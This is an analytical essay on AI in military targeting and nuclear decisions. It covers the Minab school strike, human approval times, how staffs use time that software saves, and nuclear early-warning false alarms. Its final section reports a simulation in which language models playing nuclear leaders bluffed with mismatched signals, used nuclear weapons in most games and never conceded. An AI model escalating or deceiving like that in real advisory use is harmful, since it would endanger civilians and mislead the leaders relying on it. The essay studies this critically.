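- In 2018, an image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.
- In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database.

The first two dates come from The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, and the others from Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The database still listed the compound as a military site in 2026.

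Early reports blamed people for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In March, the New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that the strike probably reflected human error. A week later, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign.

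In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry had been with a military command for months and that leaders had delayed ordering the usual intelligence review. According to Common Dreams, two of CNN's sources said senior commanders had ignored warnings about old information out of "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists. Analysts had been unable to update everything before the strikes began.

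Bloomberg's investigation in September again raised AI as a factor. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told its reporters that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. Personnel had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. Some at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

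The reported findings do not establish that Maven or Claude selected the school, or that analysts working without them would have spared it. Erfan's article and a French one, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, both describe reliance on Maven as one contributing factor among several, but their headlines go much further. Erfan's says the Pentagon blames AI for the strike, and the French one names Palantir's AI as the origin. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

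American forces made deadly mistakes before they used generative AI. Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike in the country that killed ten civilians, including seven children, after a misidentification.

The evidence for haste as a cause is stronger than the evidence for software. If CNN's sources are right, people knew that some of the data was old, and commanders went ahead to keep the lists on schedule. The school had been visibly separate from the base for about a decade, and the building could not move. The United States also chose the day the war began, so it could have delayed the strike to check. A commander might answer that surprise protects aircrews and that every day of checking risks a leak. That is a stronger reason to hurry the first strikes on air defences than to strike a site when analysts knew its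 file might be out of date.

Extra minutes would have helped only if reviewers had used them to check sources outside the database. An analyst who opened a recent satellite image could have seen the football pitch almost at once.

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for more thorough planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. According to Erfan's summary, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

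If each review takes half an hour, ten people working eight-hour days could review 160 targets a day, and one person could review 16. Even the old team couldn't have examined all 1,000 targets in a day. It could have focused on those near schools, hospitals and homes, though nobody can know whether it would have picked out Minab.

Software could help with that selection. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports a proposal by targeting experts to compare target files automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to people. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. If such a check flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, reviewing each of those for half an hour would take 25 hours, or about one shift for three people. The check would still miss a school that wasn't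 on the map, and people would have to avoid assuming that the other 950 targets were safe to strike.

### What human approval means in practice

The military responds to these concerns by saying that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the campaign that AI tools sift through vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He added that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, according to Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that AI gives an advantage in areas including targeting cycles, as Lee (2026) reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*.

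Two retired generals defended the use of AI in similar terms. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that AI should help with target selection because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, said the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

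That distinction is hard to apply to an officer who has the authority to reject a target but only 20 seconds to find a reason. Even if Cooper's assurance is true of every strike in Iran, the approvals may not have changed anything.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), on 16 September 2026. It called five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa of the University of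 Massachusetts Boston.

No serving military official was on the witness list, so the hearing did not compare the two positions directly. The witnesses' warning fits what the sources in Gaza described. For Iran, it is still an inference from the number of targets and the reported shortage of time, because the daily totals don't show how long a typical approval took. Twenty-one reviewers spending half an hour on each target could approve 1,000 in a day, but so could one reviewer spending 20 seconds on each, and Cooper's description would fit either arrangement.

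### More thought or more targets?

Suppose 90 staff each work eight hours a day, or 720 hours in all. Each target takes four hours of staff time to prepare and half an hour to review, so they complete 160 targets a day. New software then cuts preparation to five minutes. These invented figures illustrate the choices a commander would have.

| Choice | Review time per target | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|
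| No software | 30 minutes | 160 |
| Keep the number of targets the same | 4 hours 25 minutes | 160 |
| Double the review time | 1 hour | 665 |
| Keep the review time the same | 30 minutes | 1,234 |
| Cut reviews to 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 8,100 |

Under the third choice, when software removes most of the preparation, a force can double the time it spends reviewing each target and still strike four times as many. A rise in the number of targets therefore does not by itself show that people had less time to think about each one.

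If other accounts from Gaza and Iran are right, commanders spent the time saved on more targets and also cut into the time for review. The sources in Gaza described a huge rise in output and very short reviews, which is close to the last row of the table. In Iran, the tempo was more than double that of 2003, and officials told Bloomberg that personnel had much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts.

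People involved in DASH described different uses for AI's speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said that the output of DASH 2 would let commanders carry out several kill chains at once. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, hoped that AI would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". The experiments measured how fast software produces options, so we can't tell from the results which use would prevail.

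The evidence for Gaza is anonymous and disputed, and the evidence for Iran comes largely from officials explaining a disaster, who may find it convenient to blame the pace or the software. Minab may also be unrepresentative, since reviewers could have examined most of the other targets with care and taken much longer on average than that failure suggests. On balance, though, the saved time seems to have gone mainly into more targets, because commanders in both wars wanted volume and there is little sign that anyone protected a minimum time for review.

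A firmer answer would need review times for similar targets with and without the software, and the number of targets that people rejected. Those records may not exist. When asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

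## Can AI give commanders more time to think?

In Gaza and Iran, the time that AI saved seems to have gone mainly into striking more targets. Many officers and researchers hope it can go into thinking instead. Headquarters staff spend much of their day on work that takes little judgement, such as sorting reports, summarising meetings and formatting orders. If software does that work in minutes and the deadline stays the same, officers can use the time saved to ask whether a target is what it seems and whether they need to attack it at all. For this to work, the software only has to be good at routine tasks and easy to check.

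### Who makes the claim

*The Army's New Intel Playbook* (2025), an article on Military.com, states as fact that AI "frees up analysts to focus on what matters" by sorting information. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, similarly described the American military's aim as automating the "time-consuming grunt work of staff processes" while people still make the decisions. Its historical example was Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The French had more tanks, but the Germans put radios in as many vehicles as they could, and their commanders decided faster. This is an odd precedent for giving commanders more time to think, because the Germans used the time they saved to act sooner.

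Kahn was more careful, writing that AI would "in a perfect world" let people spend more time on higher-level choices, such as how to comply with the laws of war. The qualifier separates the factual claim that AI gives people more time to think, which may be false, from the claim that armed forces should use it that way, which may be right even if no army does.

Officials sometimes promise that the time AI saves will allow both more thought and more speed. The US Army's 1st Armored Division uses AI to summarise its commanders' briefings. Officials told Defence Industry Europe that this lets staff officers concentrate on critical decisions, and that they expect it to raise the division's tempo too. The division's commander, Major General Curtis Taylor, wants it to "think faster, plan more effectively", according to the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*. A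 staff could divide a saved hour between thinking longer and acting sooner, but it can't use the full hour for both.

Others want to use the time AI saves only to act faster. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point recommended using AI to compare hundreds of possible plans, because shorter planning cycles would put American forces "inside the adversary's decision timeline". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI in Iran to deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration was authentic.

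### Where eighteen minutes go

In the Air Force's DASH 3 trial, software took less than a minute to produce the kind of plan that took people about 19 minutes. Suppose a commander has 30 minutes to decide whether to send a bomber after a target, and that receiving the problem and sending out the orders takes six minutes. The table shows how much time is left to think. The planning times come from the trial, and the other figures are invented.

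| Situation | Window | Planning | Checking | Time left to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff plans by hand | 30 | 19 | 0 | 5 |
| Software plans, nobody checks | 30 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Software plans, staff checks | 30 | 1 | 6 | 17 |
| Same, but a superior wants an earlier answer | 18 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

If nobody checks the plan, the commander gains 18 minutes. Checking it for six minutes reduces the gain to 12. If a superior who knows how fast the software is then asks for the answer 12 minutes sooner, the commander is back to five minutes, with a plan the staff did not write. An enemy who learns to move targets sooner has the same effect.

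The commander could also keep to five minutes' thought per decision and take on more decisions. Planning by hand and thinking take 24 minutes per decision, so the team can make ten decisions in four hours. With unchecked software, each decision takes six minutes, so the team can make 40. With checks, each takes 12 minutes, so it can make 20. Whether the commander gets more time to think or more decisions to make depends on how many decisions other people send and how soon they want each one back, not on the software.

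More alternatives can also use up the time. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that the willingness to say no has replaced time as the scarcest resource in a headquarters. Suppose the superior leaves the deadline at 30 minutes but asks for three plans instead of one, since each takes only a minute to produce. The software takes three minutes and the checks take 18, which leaves the commander three minutes to choose, less than when the staff wrote a single plan by hand.

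The table also leaves out the thinking that officers do while they plan. If they spend more than 12 of the 19 planning minutes thinking seriously about the problem, the software reduces their total thinking time even when the deadline stays the same. Checking a plan also involves some thought, so the true break-even point is probably between 12 and 18 minutes.

### The Red Cross objection

Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explained in detail in 2023 why they doubt that using AI to speed up the early steps of a decision will leave commanders more time for tactical patience at the end. They accept that AI could help commanders collect and analyse information faster, including from the internet, and that this could reduce the danger to civilians.

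Tactical patience means deliberately waiting and observing before using force. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study by the American research organisation CNA, dates the term to 2009, during the war in Afghanistan. It gives the example of a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to look from another angle and saw that the diggers were children. In another case, a soldier at a checkpoint fired a warning flare at an approaching car, which kept coming. The air was hazy, and the soldier decided there was time for a second flare. The driver saw it and stopped.

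According to Stewart and Hinds, extra time lets people see more, understand more and develop more options. This applies throughout the process, not just in the moments before someone fires. A step that looks slow may be where officers learn something they will need later, so removing it to save time can leave them without that knowledge.

Some things can only be seen by waiting. Before an attack, analysts may study an area's pattern of life: how many civilians and fighters are there, and when they come and go. People create that pattern at the speed of ordinary life, so nobody can observe it faster. Suppose civilians cross a courtyard once every two hours on average, at random times. The chance of seeing nobody in t minutes is:

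e^(−t/120)

An observer who watches for five minutes has a 96 percent chance of seeing nobody. Watching for another 18 minutes reduces this to 83 percent, and it takes six hours to reduce it to 5 percent. The minutes that planning software saves therefore do little to help an observer find out whether civilians pass through. Even an observer who watches all morning will miss children who cross only on their way home from school.

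Understanding also takes time. Stewart and Hinds quote General Dwight Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". Officers who have worked through the terrain, the enemy's likely moves and the position of civilians know why they rejected the other plans. Officers who get a finished plan from software may not notice when one of its assumptions stops being true. Stewart and Hinds add that automated aids can make users less alert, and that a small error can grow when one program's output feeds into the next. Commanders also have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, which Stewart and Hinds think requires making the fullest use of available surveillance.

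More time also gives a commander more options. Other units can move into position or resupply, and the commander may find a way to avoid using force. Troops can warn civilians, who then have a chance to take shelter, collect food and water or leave. If software gets a plan ready 18 minutes earlier, the warning could go out that much sooner, but civilians benefit only if the commander doesn't bring the attack forward as well.

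Losing an option can make things worse even when the option has caused harm. Lewis and Ilachinski report that forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few of them hurt civilians. Civilian harm then increased overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people.

### Eight hours over Kabul

Stewart and Hinds's example is the American drone strike of 29 August 2021 in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American forces were evacuating people through the city's airport. Three days earlier, an attack there had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. Intelligence reports indicated that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would attack again and use a white Toyota Corolla. U.S. Central Command (2021) published this timeline from its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie:

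- At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla arrived at a compound linked to ISIS-K, where a man handed its occupants a bag.
- At 9:35 a.m., the car reached a second compound, which contained an aid organisation's office.
- At 3:47 p.m., it left the second compound for the last time, after men had loaded it with items that the Americans took for explosives.
- At 4:51 p.m., it parked in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport.
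- At 4:53 p.m., an American missile hit it.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, and the car posed no threat.

McKenzie said it was "not a rushed strike", because the strike cell, the team that directed the attack, had watched the car for eight hours. But he also said the team had lacked the "luxury of time" to study the pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because eight hours of following a car is little time to learn how a neighbourhood lives, especially just after the Taliban had taken over the city. Stewart and Hinds point out that older video of Kabul would not have shown how people behaved that week.

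Lack of time is only part of the explanation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led the inquiry, gave the bag as an example. It was a computer bag, and the attacker three days earlier had also used one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. If the team had watched for another eight hours, it might only have collected more events that seemed to confirm its suspicion.

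The team was also busy. In the 36 hours before the strike, the team and leaders at the airport received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, or about one every 36 minutes. The team was tracking several vehicles, and the surveillance platforms' operators could add context only through a secure chat.

Said reviewed the footage and found that a child was visible two minutes before the launch, but nobody had noticed at the time. He told reporters that he had weeks to study the data the team had to absorb in hours (Coffee or Die, *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*).

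### What software could have added

Lewis and Ilachinski considered whether AI could have prevented the strike. They suggested software that alerts the crew when civilians enter the target area and perhaps pauses the attack automatically. Drone operators often zoom in just before a strike, so they may miss people at the edge of the scene. Software could keep watching the wider view.

In Kabul, such an alert might have come two minutes before the launch, early enough to hold fire. But it would not have corrected the team's false belief that the car was carrying explosives, so the team might have overridden the pause. Forces had also mistaken civilians for a legitimate target in about half of the incidents CNA studied in Afghanistan.

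The aid office offered a much better chance, because the car first stopped there more than seven hours before the strike. Lewis and Ilachinski note that the military looked for visits to suspected enemy sites but had no equivalent process for visits that suggested someone was harmless. The organisation was registered with the US Agency for International Development, so part of the American government already knew of it. If a program had matched the compound to a list of aid offices within a minute, people would have had most of the day to ask why a suspected bomber was going there.

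This is a good example of how AI could give people time to think, though somebody would also have had to put the right address on the list. McKenzie described the compound as one "which we now know" included the office, which suggests that the strike team did not know this at the time.

Software can also help commanders observe more by searching more material than people can. If drones have recorded a street for two weeks, a program could summarise the footage in minutes, although it can't recover what the drones didn't record. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) describes a team that analysed social media during a training exercise, discovered a planned ambush and directed a combat unit away from it. RAND wants the Pentagon to use the same kind of analysis to find risks to civilians.

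Another reply to the Red Cross objection is that staffs can prepare options before a crisis. If the software compares hundreds of plans in a quiet month, officers have days to argue about the best few and learn why the others fail. Troops guarding an airport could work out in advance which gates to close if a suspicious car approached, and how much more time that would give them to watch it.

Armed forces show little sign of giving priority to tools that protect civilians. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military that chose its equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI* found a similar pattern in the United States during the war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI budget for 2026 was more than $13 billion, but none of it appeared to be set aside for tools to protect civilians, such as a no-strike list that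 updates as conditions on the ground change. The article, written by someone who had worked at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, argued that the main obstacle was a lack of investment, not the technology.

### Thinking first and drafting later

Officers can also keep their understanding of a plan by making it themselves and leaving only the writing to software. In an article for the Modern War Institute, three members of an American airborne brigade's staff described doing this at a training centre in Louisiana. The staff talked through the operation for 20 minutes while a tool transcribed the discussion. An AI tool then turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order within 30 minutes. The officers still had to check the draft, but they could compare it with a plan they already knew.

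The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, was less impressed with AI as a planner. After a year of using it, he said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are not good at developing courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Newer models may already do better, and the best specialised systems in DASH 3 far outperformed people. But as software gets better at planning, it will be harder to justify spending 20 minutes on a conversation that the software can plan without.

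The Army is also testing that kind of software. In July 2026 its researchers experimented with COA-GPT, a tool for planning courses of action, at Fort Irwin in California. The title of their announcement, U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), promises both better and faster planning. Measuring how long planning takes can show whether it is faster, but not whether it is better.

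No published trial appears to have measured how long commanders deliberate with and without AI. The DASH teams measured speed and the quality of plans, and the West Point study counted mistakes under fixed time limits. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, recommended that governments identify what they don't know about AI decision support and commission research on how to preserve human agency.

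A trial could give the same problem to four groups of staffs, two with software and two without. In each pair, one group would answer at a fixed time and the other when it was ready. The researchers would record how long each staff discussed alternatives and whether it noticed a false assumption planted in the problem. Afterwards they would turn the software off and ask the officers why they had rejected the other plans.

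If the staffs with software and a fixed deadline thought for longer and caught more false assumptions, AI would have given them useful time. If the staffs with software but no fixed deadline just answered sooner, that would suggest staffs use saved time to finish earlier, even when nobody tells them to hurry.

### Keeping the saved time

A commander can start to protect the minutes AI saves by tying each deadline to an event. Before the software runs, an officer records what will end the chance to act, such as the launcher driving away, so that a plan finished early doesn't bring the decision forward. Major General William Taylor, who commands the US Eighth Army and uses a chatbot to study his own decisions, told reporters that he wants to make them "at the right time", according to Militarnyi's *Some U.S. Military Personnel, Including Generals, Begin Using Generative Chatbots for Decision-Making*.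 The right time may be well after he is first able to decide.

Officers should also be able to see where a deadline comes from. In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, an AI system displays a countdown giving an officer 60 seconds to authorise an attack. A real officer would need to know whether the limit came from a missile in flight or from a setting somebody chose months earlier.

*AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders decide in advance when, where and in what context their staffs may use such systems. It also warns against hasty decisions based on a false idea of what AI can do.

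Limiting the number of decisions protects the commander's thinking time from other demands. In the bomber example, a limit of ten decisions in four hours would leave the commander 17 minutes to think about each one after checks. The limit has to cover alternative plans and extra briefings too, or the staff will spend the time checking those. When an eleventh decision arrives, somebody has to postpone it, refuse it or give it to another team, and all three may be impossible when the enemy sets the pace.

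People also need the freedom to wait. Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that commanders and operators need training, time, authority and institutional support to question what AI recommends. For example, an officer who delays a strike for a good reason should not be punished just because the target escapes.

A force can sometimes make waiting safer. After the first attack at Kabul airport, American troops closed the gates, which made another attack harder but also slowed the evacuation. The Corolla parked three kilometres away, about six minutes from the airport at 30 kilometres an hour. With the gates closed, the strike team might have risked watching it for longer. But McKenzie said the team fired when it did partly because hitting a stationary car was less dangerous for bystanders. If the car had driven off, the team might have had to choose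 between firing into a street and letting a suspected bomb approach the airport.

Waiting also uses resources. The Americans had as many as six drones watching the first compound that morning, and McKenzie said they lacked the resources to track anything else as closely as the Corolla. Another day of observation would have meant paying less attention to other threats. At least one of those was real, since ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport from the first compound the next day.

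Stewart and Hinds quote a planning manual's rule that if time is available and acting sooner brings no advantage, there is "little excuse for not taking the time to plan adequately". A headquarters could apply the same rule to plans written by software by requiring anyone who wants a decision before the deadline to name the advantage of acting sooner. That would be easy if the target were a launcher with its engine running, but much harder if it were a truck with a flat tyre.

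## Would AI lengthen or shorten the time for a nuclear decision?

AI could lengthen the time for a nuclear decision by recognising an attack sooner, but only if people can check its warning quickly. A president who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way has minutes to respond and can't take the response back, whereas an officer who doubts a target can often let it go and look for it again the next day.

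### From launch to decision

A nuclear missile fired from another continent takes almost 30 minutes to arrive. One fired from a submarine near the coast may take half that time or less.

Those minutes matter most under launch on warning, a policy of firing back after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The policy is meant to let a country use the missiles in its underground silos before the enemy, who knows where the silos are, can destroy them. To use those missiles, a leader has to decide while the only evidence of an attack is signals from satellites and radars.

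Several other steps use up the same minutes. The flight times in the table are typical round figures, and the other entries are assumptions.

| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 14 |
| Detecting the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Working out what it is | 3 | 3 |
| Reaching and briefing the president | 3 | 3 |
| Sending the order and firing | 4 | 4 |
| **Time left to decide** | **19** | **3** |

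Published estimates of the president's time run from two or three minutes to nearly twenty, partly because they cover different periods. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, wrote that American leaders could have less than 20 minutes after a launch is detected. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), P. W. Singer put the traditional window at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, including the time needed to verify the attack. An estimate of two or three minutes makes sense if it covers only the president's own thinking during a submarine attack.

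Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, pointed out that leaders may have days or weeks to make a nuclear decision in other situations. A government that is losing a conventional war, for example, could debate for a week whether to use nuclear weapons first. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan, however, have less time than the table suggests because their missiles travel a shorter distance.

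Singer warned that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance, could cut the window to less than ten minutes. They aren't much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but they steer around sensors, so the defender may detect them later. If a radar detected one 12 minutes before impact and the remaining steps in the table took ten, the president would have two minutes to decide. The president may get more warning than that, because satellites should still detect the heat of the large rocket that carries the glider up. Their data would show that something was coming, but not where it would land.

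### What better early warning could add

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argued that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, because it can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data. Higgins, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, made a similar argument.

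If software cut the time needed to identify the object from three minutes to one, the president would have 21 minutes instead of 19 to respond to a land-based missile, and five instead of three to respond to a submarine-launched missile. The extra two minutes would hardly change the longer decision, but they would increase the time available for the shorter one by two-thirds.

AI could also prevent some false alarms from reaching the president. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) described several ways to do this. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a sensor is broken. Technical failures have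 caused several nuclear false alarms.

But a real launch may be a test, or may be aimed at somebody else. Agahi cautioned that an AI system may lack the understanding of the political and military situation needed to judge which it is.

AI might give leaders the most extra time by detecting preparations for a launch. Amoroso and colleagues note that nuclear states have not ruled out this use. If software detected unusual activity at a missile base six hours before a launch, leaders would have six hours to telephone the other side. But SIPRI warns that a state that believes a nuclear attack is imminent may see a pre-emptive strike as its best option. These early warnings may also be less reliable than detection of a missile in flight, because an exercise can look much like preparation for war.

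### Why checking may use up the gain

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would give leaders more time, because officers would have to check every warning for rare errors, mistakes that no person would make, and faults hidden by opaque reasoning. In the submarine example, a check that took more than two minutes would leave the president with less time than before. International law is another reason to check, because it allows force in self-defence only when it is necessary and proportionate. Amoroso and colleagues point out that lawyers have hardly explored what follows if a state strikes back because it honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack.

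The argument shows that checking takes time, but not that AI would make it take longer. Today's warning systems are already partly automated and produce false alarms, and officers check their warnings. AI would add delay only if its warnings needed more checking than the ones they replaced. Unfamiliar errors and opaque reasoning are good reasons to expect this, but they don't prove it. Some checks could also run while aides were finding the president, without reducing the time for the decision.

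### Why most alarms would be false

Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose one in every 100,000 events it screens is a real attack. The detector catches 99.9 percent of attacks, which is its sensitivity, and raises a false alarm for 0.1 percent of harmless events. The chance that an alarm is right is:

(0.00001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

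If a detector that was 99.9 percent accurate screened ten million events, 100 of them attacks, it would set off about 10,000 false alarms and about 100 real ones. An officer who knew only the accuracy figure might be almost certain that an alarm was real, even though about 99 in 100 alarms would be false.

The attack rate in the example is too high, since no country with early-warning satellites has ever come under nuclear attack. If one event in 10 million were an attack, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

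The chance that an alarm is real also depends on what is happening in the world. In a crisis so tense that one event in 1,000 was an attack, the same alarm from the same detector would be right half the time. The satellite image doesn't show how likely an attack is that day, so somebody has to judge it. Training software to make that judgment would be hard because, as Messmer notes, there is little data from nuclear crises.

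### How independent sensors help

A second detector can make a warning much more reliable if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The table shows the chance of a real attack when detectors of the same quality all raise an alarm.

| Detectors that agree | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One | 1% |
| Two, with independent errors | 91% |
| Three, with independent errors | 99.99% |
| Two, where the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 9% |

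If the second detector sees nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls back to one in 100,000. Checking is well worth the time when the sensors are independent. But even when both detectors report an attack, the chance that it is real is 91 percent, so a leader who fired back on every such warning would start a war by mistake about one time in eleven.

The last row shows what happens when the detectors share a weakness. Two programs that read images from the same satellite may both mistake the same patch of sunlight for a rocket. Higgins suggested running several algorithms trained on different sets of data. This would guard against errors in one data set, but not against a misleading picture from the satellite.

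A satellite and a ground radar are much closer to independent, because sunlight that triggers a false alarm in an infrared sensor doesn't produce a radar echo. But a ground radar can't detect a distant missile until the missile rises above the horizon, which may take many minutes. For a missile launched from a submarine, radar confirmation may come too late to leave any time to think.

Software can also hide how many independent sources support a warning. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine information from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources, according to Agahi. If officers saw only one combined score, they couldn't tell whether three sensors agreed or one had outweighed the other two. Separate results for each sensor would take a little longer to read but would make the warning much easier to check.

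### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the Americans would attack with only five, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He decided it was probably a false alarm and did not report an attack. As Messmer recounts, the system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol.

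His knowledge of how a real war would probably start gave him a second way to tell an attack from a fault. Suppose a real American attack would begin with exactly five missiles in one case out of 1,000, while a fault would show about five in half of all cases. Seeing five missiles would then reduce the odds of an attack, relative to a fault, by a factor of 500. Extra minutes with the satellite image would have helped him less.

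Petrov also kept the warning from people who might have had only minutes to respond. Messmer credits him with saving the world from an accidental nuclear escalation, but nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. They might have waited for radar, which would have shown nothing. One false alarm that ended well is also too little evidence to show how often an officer who dismisses a warning is right. In a real attack, the same doubt would have used up most of the time Soviet leaders had to respond.

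Petrov's case doesn't settle the argument about AI either. A program that compared heat signatures might have identified the sunlight reflected off clouds and never raised the alarm. A neural network trained without examples of such reflections might have raised the same false alarm. And if the network had been right every day for ten years, the officer on duty would have had much less reason to doubt it.

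### Nuclear crises with AI in command

Language models could also affect a nuclear decision by advising on what to do after a warning. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how three models behaved when they made the decisions themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

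On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action didn't have to match, so a model could bluff. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

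Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios. Payne gives that percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, and also for games with at least some use of tactical nuclear weapons, which armies would use against military targets in the area of fighting. In the one exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

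The 95 percent figure is the share of games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, not the share of choices that were nuclear. Games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95 percent of games would include at least one.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program's accident rule turned a lesser action into a full nuclear exchange. But no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

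### What the deadlines did

Payne's results changed sharply when a game had a deadline. Nine games were open-ended, and in 12 the models were told when the crisis would end. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and never won. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Claude escalated about as far in both kinds of game, but its win rate fell from 100 percent in open-ended games to 33 percent in games with a deadline. All three cases of all-out nuclear war came in games with a deadline.

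These deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think about each one. They tested what models do when they are about to lose for good, and provide little evidence about the effect of hurried thinking. The results are still relevant to launch on warning, because a president facing that decision could lose the silo-based missiles within minutes.

Payne acknowledged that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have caused some of the difference. The scoring may also have encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory. Companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones, which may not play the same way.

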